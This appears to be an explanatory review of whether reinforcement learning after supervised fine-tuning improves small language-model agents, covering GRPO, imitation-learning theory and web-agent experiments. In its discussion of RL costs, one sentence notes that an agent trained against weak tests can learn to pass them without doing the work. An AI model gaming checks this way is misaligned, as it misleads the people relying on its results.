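# Does reinforcement learning after supervised agent fine-tuning add gains in small models?

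## The two training stages and what counts as an added gain

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over one or more steps. It calls a tool or issues a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Such agents fill in web forms, query databases and work in a computer's terminal. Many developers would like to run them on small models, which have roughly 0.5 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons: a small model costs less, an organisation can adapt it to its own needs, and the data stay private.

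Developers usually turn a small model into an agent in two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. In RL, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed both methods in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* and found little systematic comparison between them. Published scores tend to measure the finished agent. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, say researchers rarely isolate how much of the improvement came from RL rather than the demonstrations.

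### An agent task

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows the loop in a simple form. Each task has a written instruction and a container, an isolated miniature computer with its own files. At every turn, the model writes some reasoning and one shell command. The container runs the command and returns the output and whether the command succeeded. The attempt ends when the model declares the task done or reaches the turn limit, which was 16 during training. Automatic tests then inspect the container. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit.

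*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state *s<sub>t</sub>* as everything that has happened up to turn *t*: the instruction, the commands so far and the terminal's output. The action *a<sub>t</sub>* is everything the model generates in that turn. The model is a policy, π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*), which gives the probability of each possible action in a given state; θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the first state to the outcome.

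### Learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations are also trajectories, usually produced by another model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model, GLM-4.7, work through tasks in sandboxes, then trained the small model Qwen3-8B on sets of 10,000 of the resulting trajectories. Vattikonda and colleagues kept only successful teacher trajectories.

SFT then minimises a loss, here averaged over the demonstration trajectories:

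L<sub>SFT</sub>(θ) = − average of Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*)

If the teacher listed a directory and the small model gives that command a probability of 0.1, the step adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, the step adds about 0.7. Trainers apply the loss only to what the model itself has to write. In *IndusAgent* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter agent to inspect industrial products, a mask excludes the prompt and the tools' replies from the loss. The model still reads them as context but does not learn to predict them.

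This loss treats a demonstrated action as correct because the teacher took it, and does not measure whether the task succeeded. The small model gets no feedback on where its own choices would have led. Jiang and colleagues liken SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in robotics and control. Its known weakness is that small departures from the demonstrations lead to unfamiliar states, where further errors follow.

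### Learning from attempts

In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from a teacher's examples. Most of the small-model experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate the reward to expect from an attempt. GRPO instead compares each attempt's reward with the average across several attempts at the same task, which saves the memory and computation a second network would need.

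One update runs as follows. The model attempts a task, say, eight times, and the tests pass on two of the attempts. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the group, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. These numbers are the advantages:

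*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the advantage. To keep each update small, the usual objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the model made the attempt. Moving this ratio further outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, does not improve the objective.

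The division by the standard deviation is optional. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed it because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. With or without it, a group in which every attempt earns the same reward has advantages of zero and doesn't change the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of a GRPO update scales with √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, where *k* of *G* attempts succeed. This value is 0.43 for the group above. It peaks at 0.5 when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero when all succeed or all fail. An agent that almost always fails or almost always succeeds therefore learns little from GRPO. SFT changes the agent's success rate and so the size of these updates, which is partly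 why the effect of SFT on a later RL stage is hard to predict.

Yao and colleagues describe the standard practice in agent tasks of giving every token the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent wastes five commands and then solves the task, training reinforces the wasted commands along with the useful ones. The update again excludes the environment's replies. For example, Murphy and Saenz (2026) mask the answers of their simulated patients in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*.

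Both stages use the same form of update, which *DeepSeekMath* writes as the gradient of log π<sub>θ</sub> multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the actions come from the demonstrations and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the actions come from the model and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. Rejection fine-tuning is between the two because the model produces the attempts, but training discards the failures and copies the successes as SFT would.

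### Where RL starts, and why it matters

RL can start from an instruct model, which follows general instructions but has had no training on demonstrations of the agent task, or from a model already trained on such demonstrations. Instruct models have normally had some SFT to teach them to follow instructions, but "after SFT" here always means after training on agent demonstrations. Gandhi and colleagues started from instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and from a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on 15,000 recorded trajectories. Because these are three different models, a difference between their RL gains cannot be attributed to the demonstrations alone.

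Researchers disagree about whether the SFT stage is needed. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen 3.5 models by applying RL with no initial SFT. Yao and colleagues think a weak model needs demonstrations before it can produce attempts worth reinforcing, while a strong one can go straight to RL.

A developer who already has a fine-tuned agent must decide whether to pay for an RL stage. SFT trains on a fixed set of demonstrations, while RL needs a live environment that can run and judge thousands of attempts. In the *Tmax* set-up, six machines generated attempts for every two that did the training. The judging must also be accurate, because an agent trained against a weak test can learn to pass it without doing the work. Yao and colleagues found at least one quality problem, such as a test too weak to enforce the instruction, in more than 60% of the tasks in an earlier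 *Tmax* release. Vattikonda and colleagues, however, treat demonstrations from a large teacher as expensive and the small model's own attempts as cheap, so RL looks like a costly addition mainly when the demonstrations already exist.

### Four arms and three quantities

The cleanest way to measure what RL adds is to score one model in four conditions, or arms: untrained (the instruct model as released), after SFT only, after RL only, and after SFT followed by RL. The scores are written *S*<sub>0</sub>, *S*<sub>SFT</sub>, *S*<sub>RL</sub> and *S*<sub>SFT+RL</sub>. They give three quantities.

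- Gain of RL on the instruct model: *S*<sub>RL</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>
- Gain of RL after SFT: *S*<sub>SFT+RL</sub> − *S*<sub>SFT</sub>
- Interaction: the gain after SFT minus the gain on the instruct model

The invented success rates below, in percent, share their first three scores. Only the last arm differs.

| Pattern | Untrained | SFT only | RL only | SFT then RL | RL gain on instruct model | RL gain after SFT | Interaction |
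|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 20 | 45 | 35 | 62 | +15 | +17 | +2 |
| Saturation | 20 | 45 | 35 | 46 | +15 | +1 | −14 |
| Harm | 20 | 45 | 35 | 40 | +15 | −5 | −20 |

Stacking means that RL adds about as much after SFT as it adds to the instruct model, or more. Saturation means that RL helps the instruct model but adds little or nothing after SFT, and harm means that it makes the fine-tuned agent worse. Results can also fall between stacking and saturation. If the last arm had scored 53, the interaction would be −7, but RL would still have added eight points, which a developer might find well worth having. A negative interaction is partly expected on a percentage scale, since a model that already succeeds more often has fewer failures left to fix.

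Sagtani and Garg ran all four arms on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their tasks ask the model to diagnose a failed training job from its settings and logs, and a program grades the single structured answer with partial credit. On the hard test set, the mean reward out of 100 was 30.9 for the untrained model, 82.8 after SFT, 32.5 after RL only and 83.0 after both. RL therefore added 1.6 points to the untrained model and 0.2 after SFT, for an interaction of −1.4. On a second set with altered wording and task variants, the gains were 3.0 and 0.3. The smaller gains after SFT look like saturation, but the evidence is weak because RL barely improved the untrained model either, and the run used one training seed and a deliberately small budget of 60 GRPO steps. The model also didn't call tools or act over several turns. The more useful finding may be a possible mechanism. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that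 the fine-tuned model had not mastered, three attempts all received the same score, and GRPO gets no update from groups like that.

Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, to question a simulated patient and then commit to an action, with a small deduction from the reward for each question. The fine-tuned model already gathered information carefully. RL raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but the model then did worse on high-risk cases. The evidence is thin, with seven high-risk cases among 60 in the medication-refill task and a single training seed, but the problem is general, because RL can show a gain or a loss depending on which cases are scored.

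### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does SFT followed by RL work better?" has at least three meanings, depending on what it is supposed to be better than.

Comparing SFT followed by RL with SFT alone shows how much RL adds. This is the comparison to use when deciding whether to add an RL stage to an existing agent.

Comparing SFT followed by RL with RL alone measures the value of the demonstrations. In the harm row of the table, the combination beats RL alone by 40 to 35, even though the RL stage lowered the fine-tuned agent's score by five points. A paper can therefore truthfully report that the combination beats "pure RL" without having shown that RL added anything. Comparing the combination with the untrained model misleads in much the same way. On Sagtani and Garg's altered test set, the combination gained 51.8 points over the untrained model, and 51.5 of them came from the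 demonstrations.

The remaining comparison is with more SFT. The fine-tuned model might have improved just as much if the computation and time used for RL had gone to training on further demonstrations. Testing this requires a fifth arm, the continued-SFT control, which starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and uses the RL stage's computation and time for more SFT. If SFT alone scores 45, SFT followed by RL scores 50, and continued SFT scores 52, RL has added five points, but continued SFT has added seven with the same resources.

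Vattikonda and colleagues built a comparison of this sort for web agents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for four epochs (passes through the training data), then continued from that checkpoint to epoch 20 with either more SFT or GRPO. GRPO also has to generate its attempts, so the two budgets are not quite equal even though the number of epochs is. The plan for *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), committed before any training began, compares GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts and with the same number of sampled attempts. If GRPO still does better, the advantage can't come from extra prompts or attempts. It must come from something rejection fine-tuning lacks, such as learning from failures or sampling new attempts as the model changes.

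## Theoretical reasons for and against a further gain

RL might fix a known weakness of imitation, which is that a small departure from the demonstrations can lead to states that none of them covers. For instance, a terminal agent that edits the wrong file has to deal with error messages the teacher never caused. RL trains the model on the states its own actions lead to, including those that follow a mistake.

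### Compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this weakness in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε. The learner's expected total cost *J* then satisfies

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *T*<sup>2</sup>ε

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect, since the learner may never return to states like those in its training data. With ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 1 on a 10-step task and 25 on a 50-step task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1 and 0.5. On some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

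Agent tasks usually give a single reward at the end. A failed attempt can't lose more than that reward, so the bound falls to *T*ε. Over 10 steps, a 1% error rate at each step lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points, which is still ten times the per-step error rate.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra cost then grows roughly as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. In RL, the learner also trains on states it reached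 itself, but it gets a reward there instead of the right action, so the DAgger guarantee doesn't apply. The reason for training on those states still does.

A later analysis weakens the case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that imitation need not get worse as tasks get longer. They studied the logarithmic loss, which is the one SFT uses. For a demonstrator that always acts the same way in a given state, and *n* demonstration trajectories, the learner's shortfall in expected reward is at most

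8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *R* is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length *T* doesn't appear. The proof looks at whole trajectories instead of averaging errors over steps. Until the learner first departs from the demonstrator, the two pass through the same states, so the chance that they ever part is the same whichever of them is acting.

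The result applies to a learner that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under those conditions, no method of querying the expert during training, including DAgger, improves on plain imitation for every class of policies. Their experiments were mostly consistent with the theory. The learner's shortfall did not grow significantly with task length on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but it did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert.

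Language models reuse their parameters at every step, but a small model may well be unable to represent a much larger teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, giving distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one example. They constructed cases in which some available model is within a squared distance of ε<sup>2</sup> of the teacher, yet ordinary next-token training picks one whose squared distance is about ε<sup>2</sup>*T*. In the worst case, every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this problem, including those used in DAgger-style methods. The theorem doesn't cover RL on a final outcome, which has a different kind of objective, so whether RL would do better remains open.

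*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence of drift in agents of the relevant size, using software-repair agents with 7 and 32 billion parameters. When student and expert trajectories were converted into vectors, the two moved further apart as an attempt went on. In one attempt, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then took over and fixed it. Training on takeovers like this raised the smaller agent's success rate by a relative 14% over ordinary imitation.

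The same experiments show that training an agent on states it reaches itself isn't enough to improve it. Fine-tuning the student on its own successful attempts could make it much worse, partly because some of those attempts contained long loops of reading files. GRPO may have a similar problem when it gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit.

Other training methods can also reduce drift. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied a DAgger-style method to agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. The agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The next-best method scored 3.9 and 3.6 points lower, and it also used a teacher to guide the student on its own attempts. Both methods beat GRPO, an RL method, though the comparison is uneven because GRPO trained on only 293 selected tasks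 out of more than 2,000. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to train a small agent on its own attempts, but a weaker reason to use RL to do so when a teacher is available.

### Checking can be easier than producing

RL has another possible advantage that doesn't depend on drift. The guarantees for imitation are relative to the demonstrator's performance, which may be poor. RL instead scores the learner on the task itself, and checking whether a task is done can be much easier than doing it.

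Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, starting from a puzzle about training on human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers can either train the model directly on those comparisons or first train a reward model to predict them and then run RL against it. Adding a reward model brings in no extra human judgements and can only lose information from the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues proved that both routes lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions.

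Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise text, changing only the source of the training pairs and keeping the optimiser and settings the same. The pairs came either from a fixed dataset or from the model's fresh outputs, ranked by a reward model. Training on the fresh outputs produced better summaries, even when the model had already been trained directly on the fixed dataset.

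They explain that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so it takes less data to learn. In their maze example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. Once training has found a simple judge, RL only has to search among the policies that this judge would rate highly, while direct training has to search among all policies.

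This explanation implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. When they cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one involved almost no planning, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point in win rate. When they scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference text, it vanished, because judging overlap requires knowing the reference, and writing a top-scoring summary then only requires copying it. On normal summaries, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points across the dataset sizes they tried. They expect it to disappear with unlimited data and to be larger for agents, but they did not test agents.

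The argument for a further gain looks stronger for agents than for summaries. A terminal task comes with its own tests, so RL doesn't need a judge learned from the demonstrations, and testing a new attempt gives information the demonstrations did not contain. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the value of RL for plain text, because a model can't take back a word it has written. That reason applies less to agents, which can often reverse an edit or rerun a command.

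A checker is useful only if the model sometimes produces an attempt that passes, and how often it does depends heavily on the SFT stage. Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach solutions the model would almost never sample.

### How SFT can both enable and exhaust RL

Suppose a task takes *T* = 10 steps and every step must be right. Suppose also that each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt then succeeds with probability *q* = *p*<sup>10</sup>. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so what matters is the chance that a group of eight contains both:

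P(mixed group) = 1 − *q*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup>

At *p* = 0.7, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup> = 0.028. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.972<sup>8</sup> = 0.795, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. About 20% of groups are therefore mixed, and the other four-fifths of attempts are wasted. At *p* = 0.9, the success rate is 0.349, all eight attempts fail only 3% of the time, and 97% of groups are mixed. At *p* = 0.99, the success rate is 0.904, and attempts are wasted because all eight succeed with probability 0.904<sup>8</sup> = 0.447, which leaves 55% of groups mixed.

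| Accuracy per step | Success, 10 steps | Mixed groups, 10 steps | Success, 30 steps | Mixed groups, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 97% | 4% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 55% | 74% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 8% | 97% | 21% |

On the 10-step task, using SFT to raise accuracy per step from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the number of useful groups nearly fivefold. Raising it further to 0.99 cuts that number by almost half and reduces the possible improvement from 65 points to 10.

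*DRIFT* (2026) uses the same formula to find the useful range, and reports that at least 83.2% of groups are mixed when the success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. That range corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 0.85 to 0.98 for a 10-step task and about 0.95 to 0.99 for a 30-step task. An agent with little left to learn from short tasks may therefore still learn a lot from longer ones. Larger groups are also more likely to be mixed. With 32 attempts per group on the 10-step task, the mixed share rises from 20% to 60% at *p* = 0.7 and from 55% to 96% at *p* = 0.99, but each group takes four times as much compute.

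The independence assumption is rough. In a real task, misreading the instruction can spoil every later step, while an agent that notices a failed command can recover and succeed at a rate above *p*<sup>T</sup>. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, 99% of its groups of eight are mixed. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is the same but none of its groups are mixed. SFT can move an agent towards this all-or-nothing pattern by making it more certain of its actions, whether they are right or wrong.

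*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to write database queries, is an example of SFT enabling RL. The instruct model almost never solved the hardest questions, so the groups of answers it sampled for them were all wrong. The developers first fine-tuned it on a teacher's verified solutions to the hard questions and its own solutions to the easier ones. GRPO then worked substantially better than when applied directly to the instruct model.

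### A mathematical model of the stages

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analysed how the stages interact by replacing the language model with a system simple enough for a few equations to track its accuracy throughout training. Simulations of the system closely matched the equations.

During pretraining, a linear autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input, learns from unlabelled data which parts of the input carry signal. More data gives better features, which are then frozen. A student then makes *T* yes-or-no decisions per episode, each from a weighted sum of the frozen features. A teacher with access to the full signal defines the right answer for each decision.

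SFT and RL differ in the feedback they give. SFT compares each of the student's decisions with a label and corrects the student when they disagree, but each label is wrong with probability ε. RL gives the student a single noiseless reward at the end, only if all *T* decisions were right, and the update then reinforces those decisions.

The student earns a reward, and so an RL update, only when all *T* decisions in an episode are correct. This happens with probability *P*<sup>T</sup>, where *P* is the student's accuracy on a single decision. A student that guesses has *P* = 0.5, so with 12 decisions it earns a reward about once in 4,096 episodes. With RL alone, performance stays flat for a long time and then rises rapidly. If SFT first raises *P* to 0.8, the student earns a reward about once in 15 episodes, and most of the plateau disappears.

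SFT saved time, and longer SFT also lowered the error that RL eventually reached, though with diminishing returns. Patel and colleagues fixed the length of the student's weight vector and chose the learning rate for the fastest immediate progress, so this result may not apply to every way of training even this simple system.

Wrong labels limit what SFT can achieve. In a version without the fixed length, the student's error approaches arccos(1 − 2ε)/π as pretraining improves. If 5% of the labels are wrong, this limit is 14% of decisions, and a student with that error rate completes a six-decision episode only 39% of the time. RL can improve on this because its reward is accurate, so it has more room to add gains when the demonstrations are poor.

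Patel and colleagues then looked for the best split of a fixed computing budget among the stages. Pretraining took the largest share. With perfect labels, SFT was a better use of compute than RL, and noisier labels shifted the best split towards RL. RL's share of the whole budget first rose and then fell as the budget grew. With 30% of labels wrong, SFT followed by RL beat both SFT alone and RL alone at the same total budget, throughout the range they studied. The comparison with SFT alone corresponds to a continued-SFT control, so in this case adding RL helped more than further SFT. The exact shares mean little for real agents, because the model counts an SFT episode and an RL episode equally against the budget and leaves out the cost of labels.

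Patel and colleagues tested for the plateau in a language model, OLMo-2 1B, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They fine-tuned it on 747 worked solutions for 20, 60, 100 or 300 steps, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on the other 90% of the training problems. They trained a comparison model with GRPO only. Over three seeds, the GRPO-only model's reward stayed near zero at first, while the fine-tuned models improved sooner. This supports the claim about the plateau, but the experiment did not test the predictions about noisy labels or the compute split. It also used single written answers from a base model that had no instruction tuning. The theoretical model counts SFT and GRPO equally toward the compute budget, but in this experiment a GRPO run took eight hours and SFT took less than one.

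Several of the model's simplifications matter for agents. The student is a single linear layer making binary choices, whereas an agent writes commands and reasoning in free text. The student's earlier decisions also don't affect its later inputs, so errors can't compound. The most important simplification may be that the student's features are frozen. SFT on a real network changes its features, and a long run on narrow demonstrations could damage abilities that RL would need. That damage can't occur in the model, so its finding that longer SFT improves the final result is risky to apply to agents.

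Unlike GRPO, the model's RL rule also reinforces every fully correct episode even when all of them are correct, so a nearly perfect student keeps learning. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every episode succeeds. The model therefore explains how SFT enables RL, but not how SFT can leave GRPO with little to learn from by making such groups common.

### What the theory predicts

In theory, the gain from RL after SFT should depend on how far SFT has taken the agent. On the 10-step task, suppose the instruct model gets 70% of steps right and SFT raises this to 90%. RL would have few mixed groups to learn from before SFT and many after it, so stacking is likely. If the instruct model already gets 90% of steps right and SFT raises this to 99%, saturation is likely. Two sound four-arm experiments could therefore disagree simply because their models started at different levels or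 their tasks differed in difficulty.

The gain from RL should also depend on the demonstrations. It should be larger when they contain mistakes or come from a teacher the small model can't fully imitate, and smaller when they are accurate, plentiful and simple enough for the model to imitate.

More SFT can also raise the final score while shrinking RL's contribution to it. For example, RL might add 17 points after a short SFT stage (from 45% to 62%) but only six after a longer one (from 60% to 66%). Experiments that vary the length of SFT therefore need to report scores from both before and after RL. Researchers could also sample eight attempts per training task from both the instruct model and the fine-tuned one before RL, and count the mixed groups. If the calculation above is a fair guide, RL should add little to a model with few mixed groups.

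## A large four-arm experiment with web agents

In theory, RL after SFT could add a lot or almost nothing, depending on how well the agent already performs after SFT. Vattikonda and colleagues at ServiceNow and Mila measured the effect in web agents. They tested two small models in all four arms on two benchmarks, and ran 1,370 training configurations to find the best RL settings.

The small models, or students, were the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each learned from a larger model in its own family, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. The easier benchmark, MiniWoB++, is a set of small artificial web pages with tasks such as picking a date, ticking checkboxes or booking a flight. The harder one, WorkArena, runs on ServiceNow's business software, where the agent has to order a laptop, sort a list of users or create an incident report.

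A goal is a task combined with a random seed that fixes its details. Held-out goals are new versions of tasks the agent trained on, so they test reliability. Held-out tasks are ones it never trained on, so they test transfer. MiniWoB++ has 99 training tasks and 23 held-out tasks, and WorkArena has 24 and 7.

### Scores in the four arms

The table gives success rates in percent with standard errors. The arms labelled RL used GRPO for Llama and rejection fine-tuning for Qwen.

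| Model and test | Untrained | RL only | SFT only | SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MiniWoB++, held-out goals | 29.5 ± 2.3 | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 55.2 ± 2.5 | 67.2 ± 2.1 |
| Llama, MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | 36.4 ± 2.4 | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 56.7 ± 2.5 | 63.3 ± 2.2 |
| Llama, WorkArena, held-out goals | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Llama, WorkArena, held-out tasks | 4.2 ± 1.2 | 11.5 ± 2.3 | 26.4 ± 2.0 | 28.8 ± 2.0 |
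| Qwen, MiniWoB++, held-out goals | 32.8 ± 3.3 | 52.5 ± 3.5 | 57.0 ± 3.5 | 65.0 ± 3.4 |
| Qwen, MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | 37.0 ± 3.4 | 53.0 ± 3.5 | 56.5 ± 3.5 | 61.5 ± 3.4 |
| Qwen, WorkArena, held-out goals | 5.2 ± 2.2 | 4.5 ± 1.5 | 25.0 ± 4.3 | 32.5 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen, WorkArena, held-out tasks | 10.0 ± 3.8 | 7.0 ± 1.8 | 21.0 ± 4.1 | 25.0 ± 3.1 |

Subtracting these scores gives the gains in percentage points. The standard errors below assume that the errors in the individual scores are independent.

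| Model and test | RL gain on instruct model | RL gain after SFT | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MiniWoB++, held-out goals | +14.0 ± 4.2 | +12.0 ± 3.3 | −2.0 ± 5.3 |
| Llama, MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | +7.1 ± 4.2 | +6.6 ± 3.3 | −0.5 ± 5.4 |
| Llama, WorkArena, held-out goals | −0.3 ± 2.4 | +7.0 ± 2.9 | +7.3 ± 3.8 |
| Llama, WorkArena, held-out tasks | +7.3 ± 2.6 | +2.4 ± 2.8 | −4.9 ± 3.8 |
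| Qwen, MiniWoB++, held-out goals | +19.7 ± 4.8 | +8.0 ± 4.9 | −11.7 ± 6.9 |
| Qwen, MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | +16.0 ± 4.9 | +5.0 ± 4.9 | −11.0 ± 6.9 |
| Qwen, WorkArena, held-out goals | −0.7 ± 2.7 | +7.5 ± 5.4 | +8.2 ± 6.0 |
| Qwen, WorkArena, held-out tasks | −3.0 ± 4.2 | +4.0 ± 5.1 | +7.0 ± 6.6 |

Llama's results on MiniWoB++ look like stacking. On held-out goals, RL added 14.0 points to the instruct model and 12.0 after SFT. On held-out tasks, it added 7.1 and 6.6. (The RL-only score is 43.5 ± 3.5 on both tests, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

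On WorkArena's held-out goals, RL did not improve the instruct model but added 7.0 points after SFT, so the demonstrations seem to have made RL possible. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute the failure of RL alone to sparse rewards and unstable learning. The successes were probably concentrated in a few easy tasks, which would leave most groups of eight attempts with no reward. If every task had the average success rate of 8.3%, half of the groups would contain both successes and failures, so the low average alone doesn't explain the failure.

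The pattern reverses on WorkArena's held-out tasks, where RL added 7.3 points to the instruct model but only 2.4 after SFT. For the same model and benchmark, the results therefore suggest that gains from SFT and RL either stack or saturate, depending on which test is used.

Qwen's results on MiniWoB++ fall between stacking and saturation. Training on its own successes added 19.7 points to the instruct model's score on held-out goals and 8.0 points to the SFT model's. On WorkArena, the same method helped only after SFT. These results don't show how GRPO would have performed on Qwen, but they suggest that a small agent can gain several points after SFT without learning from its failures. However, rejection fine-tuning made Lauffer and colleagues' software-repair agents worse.

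All eight interactions are less than two standard errors from zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL adds more or less after SFT than before it. The gain from RL after SFT is clearer, since it is positive in all eight rows and more than two standard errors above zero for Llama on the held-out goals of both benchmarks. The eight rows aren't independent, because each agent appears in two of them.

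### The comparison with further SFT

Vattikonda and colleagues continued training Llama from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with either SFT or GRPO, to check whether it just needed more training of any kind. On WorkArena, both versions gradually approached the teacher's success rates on individual tasks, and the GRPO version finished slightly ahead.

In the four-arm experiment, each run's reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best on held-out goals, after smoothing over three neighbouring checkpoints. The SFT-only score is therefore close to the best that SFT reached, while RL could start from an earlier, weaker checkpoint. Llama's 12.0-point gain on MiniWoB++ is measured against that near-best SFT score, so RL probably raised the checkpoint it started from by more than 12.0 points.

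This makes the result more useful to a developer than an ordinary gain over the starting checkpoint, because it suggests that more SFT on the same kind of demonstrations would not have closed the gap. Better demonstrations might have, since the ones used all came from one teacher that succeeded on only 36.0% of WorkArena's held-out goals.

RL also brought the students level with or past their teachers on MiniWoB++. Llama scored 55.2% on held-out goals after SFT and 67.2% after SFT and RL, while its teacher scored 63.2%. Qwen rose from 57.0% to 65.0%, while its teacher scored 61.0%. The students led by at most about 1.25 standard errors, so it is safer to say they matched their teachers. This fits the argument that checking a task can be easier than doing it.

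### Transfer to new tasks

After SFT, RL helped less on held-out tasks than on held-out goals in all four pairs of results. The difference was largest for Llama, whose gain from RL fell from 12.0 points to 6.6 on MiniWoB++ and from 7.0 to 2.4 on WorkArena. On WorkArena's held-out goals, RL closed about half the gap between the SFT-only Llama agent and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but on the held-out tasks it closed only 8%.

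Part of the difference may come from choosing checkpoints by their scores on held-out goals, which favours that test. The WorkArena transfer test also has only seven tasks, so a gain of 2.4 points could come from one task going from never solved to solved 17% of the time. Repeating the same tasks makes each score more precise, but doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

The held-out tasks are also not very new, since six of the seven closely resemble a training task. For example, the agent trains on ordering a sales laptop and sorting the user list, and is tested on ordering a developer laptop and sorting the asset list. Only the task of impersonating another user has no obvious counterpart. The held-out tasks can even be easier than the training tasks, as they were for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded on 70.0% of the held-out tasks and 52.5% of the held-out goals.

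*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a possible reason for weak transfer. It ran 300 steps of GRPO on Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, using customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ². One run started from the base model and another from a version fine-tuned on an expert's trajectories. The run from the fine-tuned version earned more reward in training but did no better on held-out tasks. The paper suggests that SFT had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that RL on those tasks then strengthened these patterns.

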